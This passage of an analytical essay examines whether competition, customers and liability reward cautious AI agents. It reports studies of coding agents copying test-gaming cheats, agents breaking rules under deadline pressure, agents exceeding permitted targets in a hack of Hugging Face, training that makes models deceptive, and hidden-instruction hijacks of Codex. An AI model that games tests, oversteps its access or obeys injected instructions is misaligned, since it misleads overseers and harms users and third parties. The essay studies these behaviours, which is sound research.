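The evidence for a 14% rise in flagged sales pitches is weaker than it first appears, because the whole rise comes from one of GPT-4o's three scoring runs. In the other two, GPT-4o flagged 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before and after training with text feedback. On social media, Llama won more often while inventing fewer figures. The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and location. Populist language and misrepresentation still rose, by 19% and 18% on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average.

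Misconduct also explains little of the models' success. Training raised the share of Qwen's posts with invented figures by about 3.1 percentage points. Even if each of those extra posts had raised the chance of winning from 50% to 100%, they would account for only 1.6 of the 7.5 points gained. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation gives 0.2 of 5.9 points. A seller who deleted every flagged message would apparently keep most of the gain, unless it came from milder exaggeration that the checks missed.

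The gain carries over to real people. In 925 choices, 38 participants favored the pitches of the Llama model trained with text feedback over those of the untrained model 56.2% of the time. But this doesn't show that the participants preferred the deceptive pitches.

This training resembles a market in that it keeps the messages an audience prefers and discards the rest. But the messages all come from one model, so no honest seller loses customers to a dishonest one. The simulated people also saw only the two messages and could not check invented figures against another source. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training for popularity can make a model less honest as a by-product, but weak evidence that dishonest sellers would drive out honest ones.

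### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether coding agents copy one another's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions required agents to report a task they could not complete and forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

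When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code and see whether the automatic check had accepted it. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Many agents still cheated after seeing a cheat rejected. When agents read a line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that even a rejected one shows them a method that works.

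Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabeled code of six neighbors, and planted one agent that always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

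The cheating spread through imitation rather than selection, since the models' weights never changed and nobody replaced honest agents with cheating ones. It still matters for the argument about competition, because the agents copied one another even though cheating earned their operators nothing. Once an agent sees other agents' work, it may stop following a limit that exists only in its instructions.

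Selection would start when an operator chose between models, a step Vaid's experiments do not include. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An operator who only counted passed tests would rank it below the models that cheated, but one who read the reports would rank it above them.

### Rules that stand in the way of the goal

Competition can also affect agents indirectly, through tight deadlines and budgets. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents tasks in which a rule obstructed the goal, such as reaching Tokyo by 9 a.m. under a ban on air travel. They adapted three existing test environments (travel planning, websites and software tools) and added a medical scenario.

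The study measured what share of the rules an agent followed and how often it succeeded. Reaching the goal counted as success even if the agent broke rules on the way. If no permitted plan existed, a well-explained refusal also counted.

| Model | Rules kept, low → high pressure | Success, low → high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% → 32.2% | 13.1% → 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% → 32.8% | 12.2% → 11.6% |
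| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% → 39.7% | 48.1% → 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% → 46.8% | 66.3% → 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% → 54.5% | 60.9% → 69.0% |

Under pressure, GPT-4o broke more rules and succeeded more often, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and both Qwen models broke more rules and succeeded less often. Jiang and Tang emphasize GPT-4o and conclude that capable agents trade safety for success, but the other three models broke more rules as part of doing worse work overall.

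Ranking these five models by success under pressure gives the same order as ranking them by rules kept, so an operator who chose the most successful model would pick GPT-4o, which also kept the most rules. Choosing between models by success could therefore favor rule-keeping here, probably because better models do better at both, even though GPT-4o itself gained by keeping fewer rules. On SABench, by contrast, success and unauthorized changes were almost unrelated across models. Five models are too few to settle the matter, and all five are old by the standards of late 2026.

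Repeating the rules prominently in the instructions didn't stop GPT-4o's decline. Hiding urgency and failed attempts from the part of the system that makes plans raised the share of rules Gemini 2.5 Pro kept under pressure from 46.8% to 55.8%, and its success rate from 58.5% to 62.0%. The higher success rate would give an operator a commercial reason to adopt such a safeguard. However, the agents in the experiment had no rivals, and nobody removed the less successful ones.

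### What programmers do with approval prompts

Users decide more directly how much to restrain an agent when they choose how closely to supervise it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it changed files or ran most commands. Users could pre-approve particular commands or turn off all the prompts in a "bypass" mode.

Experienced users let agents run without manual approval more often than new users do. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Some of this difference may exist from the start, since people who go on to use the tool hundreds of times are probably keener on it than those who stop early. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new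 users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

Users approve nearly all the permission prompts they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless.

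In a more revealing test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, and missed only six that testers had rejected.

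Mistakes in the test environment could not damage the testers' own projects, so the testers may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. But an independent survey also suggests that people often approve actions without much scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's *code*, the figure was still 61%. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, 70% approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none, and the gap remained after adjusting for how much they used agents.

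### A cheaper form of restraint

The classifier is part of a setting called auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions and the user sees far fewer prompts. Its default rules block irreversible deletions, leaks of internal data and changes to shared resources that the agent didn't create. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

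In Anthropic's March test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses, it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic warned that auto mode does not replace careful human review of important infrastructure.

A rough calculation shows why users might prefer it anyway. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A programmer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands has to read about 7,400 prompts to stop one, which takes around ten hours at five seconds per prompt. A classifier that catches 89% has to check only about 1,100 commands to stop one. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured among its own employees in March, it would also block four or five harmless commands in those 1,100.

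Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. Enterprise customers and those using Claude Code through cloud platforms still had to opt in. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps on the same plans. By December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions in recent versions of Claude Code.

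### Does auto mode make programmers more productive?

According to Anthropic, auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). The mode could plausibly cause this, since Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning.

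But Anthropic's announcement describes no random assignment, and the people who adopt a new mode may already be more productive. Suppose keen users ship 12 changes a week and others ship 8, whichever mode they use. If three quarters of auto-mode users are keen but only a fifth of the rest are, the averages are 11 and 8.8, a 25% gap even though the mode has no effect. Teams with thorough automated tests may also find it easier both to leave an agent unattended and to ship quickly. The staggered change of defaults offers a better test, because one could compare the change in output on the plans that switched in August with the change on Enterprise plans over the same weeks.

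Even if the mode causes the whole 25%, the figure only compares two ways of restraining an agent, so it doesn't measure the advantage of an unrestrained one. The argument about competition depends on the difference in output between auto mode and bypass mode, which the announcement doesn't give. That difference is probably small, since the classifier delays few actions and rarely blocks harmless ones. A firm that banned only bypass mode might therefore lose almost nothing, though it might fall behind its rivals if it banned auto mode too.

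### Do users reject restraint or its price?

The usage figures fit two accounts of what users want. Users may drop restraint as soon as they can, or they may drop only the restraint that takes up their time and accept restraint that doesn't.

The bypass figures support the view that people simply drop restraint. In data Anthropic published in August, 62% of users had used bypass mode or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Auto mode had existed since at least March, so users in many of those sessions may have passed up a less burdensome safeguard. Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with other safeguards.

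Other behavior suggests that users object mainly to the effort. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Reviewing a plan takes one decision and can prevent many unwanted actions. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for clear limits, visible actions or reversible effects. Half of the developers said they had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked. The developers were volunteers, but many of them wanted something close to a limit on side effects.

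Some companies acted on that demand. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a similar filter because programmers hated the prompts and the company considered skipping them too dangerous. Businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models mostly keep limits too. Anthropic estimates that 80% of the actions it sampled came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. That estimate relies on Claude's classifications, which it made from partial information.

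The evidence, on balance, suggests that most users object to the inconvenience of restraint rather than to restraint itself. But a quarter of sessions run in bypass mode, which is too many to ignore, and adoption of auto mode since August is hard to interpret because users who leave it on by default have not necessarily chosen it. Uptake among Enterprise customers while they still had to opt in would be better evidence, but Anthropic's announcement names only a few adopters and gives no overall share.

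Users can also move their work to a less restrictive agent. This would take little effort, since 91% of respondents in the survey by Wu and colleagues used at least two coding agents. However, Anthropic's most prominent rival, OpenAI, has moved in a similar direction to Anthropic. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes an "Auto-review" setting in OpenAI's Codex that hands final approval to a separate reviewing agent. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, 19% of attempts to hijack Codex with hidden instructions succeeded in its "Full Access" mode, compared with 6% with Auto-review. Users who remove the limits therefore take on some of the risk themselves. The usage figures count modes within one product, so they cannot show whether agents with few limits are winning customers from more cautious ones.

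### From approval prompts to impact penalties

A programmer who turns off approval prompts gets the same plans sooner but loses a check that, judging by the testers, catches about one dangerous command in seven. An operator who sets the penalty weight λ to zero changes the plans themselves, so the evidence on prompts is only a partial guide to what operators will do. It shows that people resist restraint that wastes their time, but not how much task performance they would give up for a more careful result.

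The two safeguards also protect different people. Auto mode mostly prevents damage that would fall on the user or the user's employer. Its rules cover shared resources too, but the classifier can allow an action it would otherwise block if the user requests it clearly enough. An impact penalty counts the disruption even if the user asked for it.

A little evidence suggests that users limit their agents for other people's sake. The Nuro engineer goes back to manual approval when the agent comments on colleagues' code. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Vorwerck presents both as satisfied customers on a company blog, so they may not be typical. Both would also have to deal with the recipients again and answer for a bad message, which they wouldn't have to do if an agent overwrote a stranger's files.

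The most encouraging parallel is that a provider can reduce the burden of restraint on users. The classifier uses extra computing, and in August Anthropic stopped charging users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for it. It also turned auto mode on for people who had never chosen a setting. A provider could do both with an impact penalty, by measuring impact at its own expense and setting a sensible λ by default. But it could not restore the work the agent gives up by choosing a lower-impact plan. Where that loss is large, users would still have a reason to change the default.

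## Whether customers and owners reward cautious agents

The simplest reply to the third premise is that careless agents lose customers, because a firm whose data an agent has damaged will switch to another operator and warn other firms. An operator known for careful agents can charge more or win more work. Owners also want cautious agents, because an agent that pursues something other than its job wastes their money. On this view, the operator's gain t from running a penalty exceeds its cost c even without courts or regulators.

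### Competition as a source of alignment

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has also given AI companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. The main example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic scenarios to try to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and other misbehavior. A separate model scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has called it the company's first alignment metric to "hill-climb on", meaning a number that engineers can keep improving. During 2025 the misalignment scores of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fell sharply while the models became more capable, though Rinehart treats xAI as an exception.

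This trend counts against the idea that competition always erodes safety, but it doesn't show that customers caused the improvement. Employees' convictions or fear of regulation could also have caused it. If customers were the cause, xAI should have lost business for lagging, and Rinehart offers no evidence on whether it did. A tool like Petri also makes alignment easier to achieve, which helps restraint by lowering c rather than raising t. Rinehart warns that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

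Providers advertise restraint. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls the model its most aligned and tells customers they can delegate to it with more confidence. The evidence includes a test that OpenAI built after a July 2026 incident in which agents running its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

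Customers' complaints can also influence a provider's priorities. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) described mostly negative feedback on the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The model solved very hard problems but often misread what the user wanted, and "mission creep" was common. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the new models needed more work to be pleasant to use and promised to prioritize this in upcoming releases. Fixing an agent's tendency to do more than its user asked may also reduce the damage it does to others, but these complaints came from users whose own intentions the model had missed.

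### Rival providers whose biases cancel out

Competition might serve users even if no provider fully shares their aims. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor who consults several medical AIs. Each AI promotes patients' recovery but also favors its sponsor's drugs. Favoring one company's drugs means disfavoring its rivals', so the biases cancel out on average if every company sponsors an AI.

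The general condition is that the user's interests lie within the range spanned by the providers' aims. Let u be the value to the user of taking action a when the state of the world is y, and Uᵢ its value to provider i. There must be weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant k such that

|Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + k − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the world. The smaller ε is, the better some weighted average of the providers' aims matches the user's.

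In one version of the model, the user evaluates every provider's AI and then signs up with the best. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium the user does as well as with a perfectly aligned AI, to within 2ε. Suppose the user did worse than that. Any provider could then win the user by offering what a perfectly aligned AI would offer. No provider wants to change its offer in equilibrium, so each must like the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one. The current outcome must then also score at least as high on a weighted average of their aims. But that average nearly matches the user's own aims, so the user can't be doing that much worse, which contradicts the assumption.

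The guarantee weakens if all providers are biased in the same direction. Suppose three providers want what the user wants but also value the user's time on their product, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The user gives that time zero weight, and no average of the providers' weights is zero. If time on the product runs from 0 to 1, the best possible match has ε = 0.1, and the theorem's bound on the user's loss is 0.2.

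To test the condition, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then made up to 100 imperfect copies of it by rephrasing its instructions. The best weighted mix of the copies matched the original much better than any single copy did. They found the same pattern with film ratings and opinion polls. This is good evidence that scattered errors can average out, but weaker evidence about whether commercial interests that every provider shares would do the same.

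The theorem is bad news for strangers because it covers only the aims of the user and the providers. If the user would rather have a job done quickly than protect other people's files, then under the condition above, competition delivers almost exactly what the user wants, even if that damages the files. A provider that cared about the strangers could not prevent this by offering a more careful AI, because the user would choose another one.

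### What prices can do for owners

An owner whose agent works for its own ends faces a version of the same problem inside the firm. Pinter's model, in which agents divert computing capacity from useful work to a task that only raises their own score, shows how far market prices can solve it. A software agent might, for example, spend its capacity on passing performance tests without writing the software the firm needs. The agent chooses the diverted capacity b to maximize

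m × profit from the remaining capacity + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

Here ψ is how much the agent values its score, b₀ sets how quickly diverting more capacity stops adding to that score, and m is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after losses that hit every firm at once. The agent diverts capacity until the last unit adds as much to its score as it would have added to expected profit.

In Pinter's main numerical example, each firm has one unit of capacity. If its agents divert nothing, the last bit of useful capacity earns a profit of 0.20 per unit. If agents everywhere divert half, that profit rises to 0.35 per unit, because useful capacity is scarcer and wages have fallen. Each further bit of diversion also adds less to the agent's score. If no shared loss were possible, these two effects would lead agents to stop diverting at about 1.4% of capacity.

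The shared loss weakens this restraint. In the example, it destroys 99% of output and becomes more likely as total diversion rises. It reduces profits but not the agents' scores, so agents gain less from useful work as the loss becomes more likely. In one possible equilibrium, agents divert about 3% of capacity and the chance of the loss is 14%. In another, they divert about 87%, the loss is almost certain, and firms expect to keep only about 2% of their income, so agents have little reason to do useful work. A third equilibrium, at 35%, is a tipping point. If agents expect slightly more diversion than that, their choices lead towards 87%, and if they expect slightly less, towards 3%.

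Pinter chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism. For more plausible ones, he asked four language models to estimate how a population of 10,000 software firms would behave over a year. Each of their 12 central assessments gave a single equilibrium, with diversion of 1% to 7% and a shared loss probability of 0.1% to 1.3%. The common risk added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. These figures are the models' guesses, and two of the 36 further scenarios the models supplied gave loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

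Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that doesn't work. They don't necessarily buy too little of it. When all firms verify more, useful work expands and firms compete for staff, which raises wages, so each owner gains less than expected. Without the shared risk, people would be slightly better off if all owners cut verification a little. With the risk, verification also makes the loss less likely, so the same cut could leave people better or worse off.

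Pinter gets a clearer result for how owners divide their budgets between AI capacity and verification. Each owner buys too much capacity relative to control because the risk it adds falls mostly on others. If all firms move a little money from capacity to verification, people are better off, because better control makes up for the lost capacity and the shared risk falls.

Prices restrain Pinter's agents only because diversion reduces profit. An agent that overwrites strangers' files to finish its job sooner isn't diverting anything, so prices give it no reason to stop.

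### Why careful operators can leave the market

Even customers who want careful agents may not get them if they can't tell which agents are careful. The economist George Akerlof explained this problem in 1970 in "The Market for 'Lemons'", using used cars as an example. Sellers know which cars are bad, but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality falls, buyers lower their offers, and more good cars leave the market.

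Suppose customers would pay 10 for a job by a careful agent and 7 for the same job by a careless one, because careless agents sometimes damage the customer's data. The job costs the operator 9 with a careful agent and 6.5 with a careless one. Careful work creates more value, 1 per job instead of 0.5. But if customers can't tell the agents apart and half are careless, they will pay only 8.5. Careful operators lose 0.5 per job and leave, and the price falls to 7.

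Careful operators can cover their costs if at least two thirds of the agents are careful. But an operator can profit by lowering λ to make a careful agent careless, whereas a car's owner can't profit by turning a good car into a bad one. If 80% of agents are careful, the price is 9.4, and an operator that switches off its agent's penalty raises its profit per job from 0.4 to 2.9. Even a market that starts out mostly careful can therefore lose its careful agents. In the models of selection where restraint survives, this doesn't happen because whoever rewards restraint can at least partly see it.

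Reputation helps careful agents only if customers learn from experience, but serious accidents are rare. If a careful agent damages data in 1 of every 1,000 jobs and a careless one in 2, a customer who runs 50 jobs a month will see an accident every 20 months on average with the first agent and every 10 months with the second. That is far too few accidents to judge by, since telling the two agents apart with reasonable confidence would take about 23,000 jobs with each.

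An outside tester could run those jobs once and publish the result for every customer. Detecting larger differences takes far less testing. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted target 48% of the time. An agent with that rate has only about a 1 in 700 chance of getting through ten independent trials without doing so. An outsider with access to the model could repeat OpenAI's test.

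To make restraint pay, a certificate would have to reveal more than the penalty weight, which an operator can set high while measuring impact badly. Testers would need to observe the agent's behavior:

- on jobs where the damage falls on someone other than the client;
- on jobs valuable enough to outweigh a fixed penalty;
- under conditions that the agent cannot distinguish from ordinary work.

They would also need a way to confirm that operators run the version they submitted, perhaps through unannounced checks. A customer worried only about its own data would have little reason to pay for the tests on strangers' data, though an insurer might.

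### Models that guess

The trust argument should work best where carelessness hurts the customer and anyone can look up how careless each product is. Both conditions hold for models that guess. When a model doesn't know a fact, it can admit this or give a confident wrong answer, which the customer may rely on. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

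| Model | Hallucination rate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November 2026 |

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

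Guessing rates have fallen sharply at some companies. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* gives a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Those results come from an older set of questions, but the change of questions probably doesn't explain drops this large. Providers evidently can reduce guessing, and some have chosen to.

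But competition hasn't made every developer reduce guessing. OpenAI's guessing rate went back up in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra still ranked second on the firm's overall index of model ability. Some buyers may reasonably accept more guessing in exchange for more knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, while Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. A customer who checks every answer might prefer Opus, but one who acts on answers without checking them would probably be safer with Carbon.

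Sales could show which of these options buyers want, but Google had released Carbon only to selected users in October. Whether a model guesses is also only a partial guide to its restraint, since a model that admits it doesn't know a fact may still be careless with files.

### What business buyers say they want

A survey of companies by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, quoted in Willison (2024), offers some support for the trust argument. Security and safety was the most common reason companies gave for moving to a new language model (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%). The differences are small, and companies could easily have taken "security and safety" to mean protecting their own data. Menlo also invests in Anthropic, which markets itself on safety.

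Other evidence suggests that customers care most about performance. *Remarkably Rapid Rollout of Foundational AI Models at the Enterprise Level*, by the investment firm Lightspeed, quotes a consumer internet company as saying that quality and performance were "by far the most tracked metrics" and everything else was secondary. That is only one buyer's opinion, but companies have no use for a careful AI system that can't do the job. Caution may matter mainly when companies choose between systems that already perform well enough.

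Customers can also trust a supplier because it is familiar. In a survey covered by eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race*, 65% of respondents preferred products from their existing suppliers when these were available, citing trust, easy integration and simpler purchasing. Such loyalty protects a supplier from a slightly faster rival whether the supplier is careful or careless. It may not last. Clark reports in *The End of LLM Loyalty* that companies now switch models for cost and reliability as well as trust, and that software for running several models at once has made switching easier.

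### Anthropic's success and its possible causes

If customers reward safety, Anthropic should be the best example. According to the survey that Willison quotes, its share of the business market rose from 12% to 24% in 2024, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 34%. According to later Menlo figures, quoted by the website State of AI, Anthropic had 40% of business spending on access to models by late 2025, OpenAI had 27% and Google had 21%.

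VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's safety obsession became enterprise AI's killer feature* suggests that safety could help a developer sell to companies. In its account, a 153-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, allows discussions with a company's purchasing staff that a 60-page one doesn't. This is plausible, since those staff have to justify their choice to lawyers and security teams. But length is a poor sign of safety, because a careless developer can also write a long document.

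Anthropic may have grown simply because its models were very good. Menlo linked the 2024 gains to companies switching from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once it became the leading model, and State of AI also attributes the later shift to performance. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' overall index, so even a company that did not care about safety had good reason to buy it. A reputation for safety also does not guarantee more caution on every measure, since Claude Opus 5.5 guessed as often as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

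Anthropic's market share shows that a company can emphasize safety and still win customers, but not that customers paid for the safety. A better test would follow Anthropic's customers through a period when a rival had the stronger model at a similar price. If careful buyers stayed while others left, that would suggest they valued trust, though the test would first have to account for the preference for existing suppliers found in the survey.

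### Protection for customers and for everyone else

How much customers will pay for caution depends on how much of the damage they would bear. Suppose a shortcut saves the customer 20 on a job but causes expected damage of 50. If the customer bears all the damage, an agent that avoids the shortcut leaves them 30 better off. If strangers bear 40 of the 50, the customer saves 20 and loses only 10, so they prefer the careless agent even though the shortcut does more harm than good. In this example, a self-interested customer prefers the cautious agent only if they bear more than two fifths of the damage.

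Making agents' behavior visible doesn't remove this limit. Customers could use a perfectly accurate certificate to find agents that protect them, but customers who don't care about strangers could also use it to find the agents that are fastest because they skip precautions that protect strangers.

Some harm to outsiders also hurts the operator. OpenAI built its test of overreach after its agents had harmed Hugging Face, and then used the result to sell its next model. Customers may worry that an agent that breaks into a stranger's systems could later break into theirs, and few companies want to be named in news stories about such a break-in. But Hugging Face is well known in the industry and could identify what had happened to it, while someone who finds a shared file overwritten may never learn whose agent did it.

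Trust does even less to prevent a gradual loss of human influence. Customers can complain about a deleted database, but agents may slowly take over a profession without causing any such accident. Each company gains from handing work to agents, and its own purchase makes almost no difference to the overall result.

One of Pinter's examples shows how far the interests of owners and workers can diverge. AI takes over more tasks, cutting the share that needs human labor from 65% to 55%, while AI capacity stays the same. The agents' useful work becomes more valuable, and they divert 6.6% of their capacity instead of 11.4%. Output rises by about 5% and wages fall by about 11%. Owners' income, before any shared loss, rises by about 35%, so they have reason to welcome both the better-behaved agents and the automation that lowers wages.

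## Whether liability and insurance make caution pay

Customers who don't care about harm to strangers won't pay an operator extra to prevent it, but a court can still make the operator pay for the harm. The gain t from using an impact penalty then includes the damages the operator avoids paying, so restraint can be profitable even if customers don't value it.

Suppose caution costs an operator 20,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance that its agents cause a third-party loss of 1,000,000 from 5% to 1%. The expected loss falls from 50,000 to 10,000 a year, so society saves 40,000 at a cost of 20,000. But if the operator expects to pay only a share q of any loss, caution saves it 40,000 × q, which exceeds 20,000 only when q is above one half.

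An operator can easily end up paying for only part of the damage its agent does. Some victims never learn whose agent harmed them, and for others a lawsuit would cost more than they could win. Those who do sue often settle for less than they lost. If an operator expects to pay 40% of the damage, it will skip a $50 precaution that would prevent $100 of damage, because the precaution would save it only $40.

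### Operators that cannot pay

An operator may also have too little money to pay in full for the harm it might do. The economist Shavell (1986) analyzed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Such an operator treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. If the operator in the example has only 300,000, caution saves it at most 4% of that, or 12,000 a year. It would lose 8,000 a year by being careful, even if every victim sued and won. If the possible loss were 10 million, caution would save society 400,000 a year but the operator still only 12,000.

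The effects of the two shortfalls also multiply. An operator with 800,000 in assets would choose caution if it were sure to face a judgment, and so would a richer one that expected to pay 60% of the time. But an operator with 800,000 in assets and a 60% chance of paying would save only 19,200 through caution, slightly less than caution costs.

An operator with limited assets can still have reason to take some care. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs 5,000 and lowers the chance of the loss from 5% to 3%. The operator with 300,000 saves 6,000 in expected liability and adopts it, but won't spend the other 15,000 to get from 3% to 1%. Shavell proves more generally that under strict liability, care rises with assets, starting from none for the poorest injurers. An operator in this position might keep its agents' penalty but give it a low weight.

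This can put careful firms at a disadvantage. A well-funded operator that takes full care spends 20,000 on caution and expects to pay 10,000 in damages, for a total of 30,000. The careless operator with 300,000 in assets expects to pay 15,000, so it can undercut the careful one. Agent businesses can start with little capital because they can rent models and computing power, and a large company can put its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with few assets.

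### What a victim has to prove

Under *negligence*, a victim must show that the operator failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, the operator pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. *Product liability* applies to makers and sellers of defective products, and the victim usually must prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless.

Shavell finds that a negligence rule works better than strict liability when injurers have limited assets, because an injurer who takes proper care is not liable. In the example, a careful operator would pay 20,000 for caution and nothing in damages, while a careless one would expect to lose 5% of its assets. Caution is therefore cheaper for an operator with more than 400,000 in assets. Under strict liability, the operator would need more than 500,000, because it would still pay for the accidents that caution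 fails to prevent.

But the victims then bear the losses from those accidents. Under negligence, an operator whose agents earn 5,000 a year after the cost of caution will keep running them, even though they cause 10,000 a year in expected damage. The 400,000 figure also assumes that courts always recognize carelessness. A victim might have to show which penalty weight the agent ran under, how it measured impact and what a reasonable operator would have chosen. If victims could prove carelessness less than 40% of the time, negligence would not make caution pay for any operator, however rich.

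*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure to liability. An operator that logged its penalty weights and the tests behind them could use the log as evidence of care. A careless operator has an incentive not to keep such a log, unless courts treat missing records as a sign of fault.

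Strict liability avoids arguments over how much weight an agent should give its side effects. US law applies it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, and the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat frontier AI development the same way. The case is weaker for an agent that books restaurants, because it does little damage even when it misbehaves.

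### Developer, deployer or user

An agent can't pay damages, so the victim has to sue a person or company. The main candidates are the developer who built the model, the deployer who runs the agent and the user who gave it the task. One firm can hold all three roles.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to avoid liability for its chatbot's incorrect advice about bereavement fares by suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars to a customer who had relied on the advice. The decision binds no other court, and the case was unusually easy to prove because the victim was a customer with a record of the conversation.

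California has barred the same defense by statute. Since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't escape liability by arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case, including causation.

If the developer pays for harm but the deployer sets the side-effect penalty λ, the deployer has no legal reason to keep it high. Two model bills from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, assign liability differently. One makes frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and exempts deployers and users. This reaches the companies most able to pay, but leaves each deployer free to weaken its own agents' limits. The other, a product liability bill, lets victims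 hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each party's share based on its contribution to the harm.

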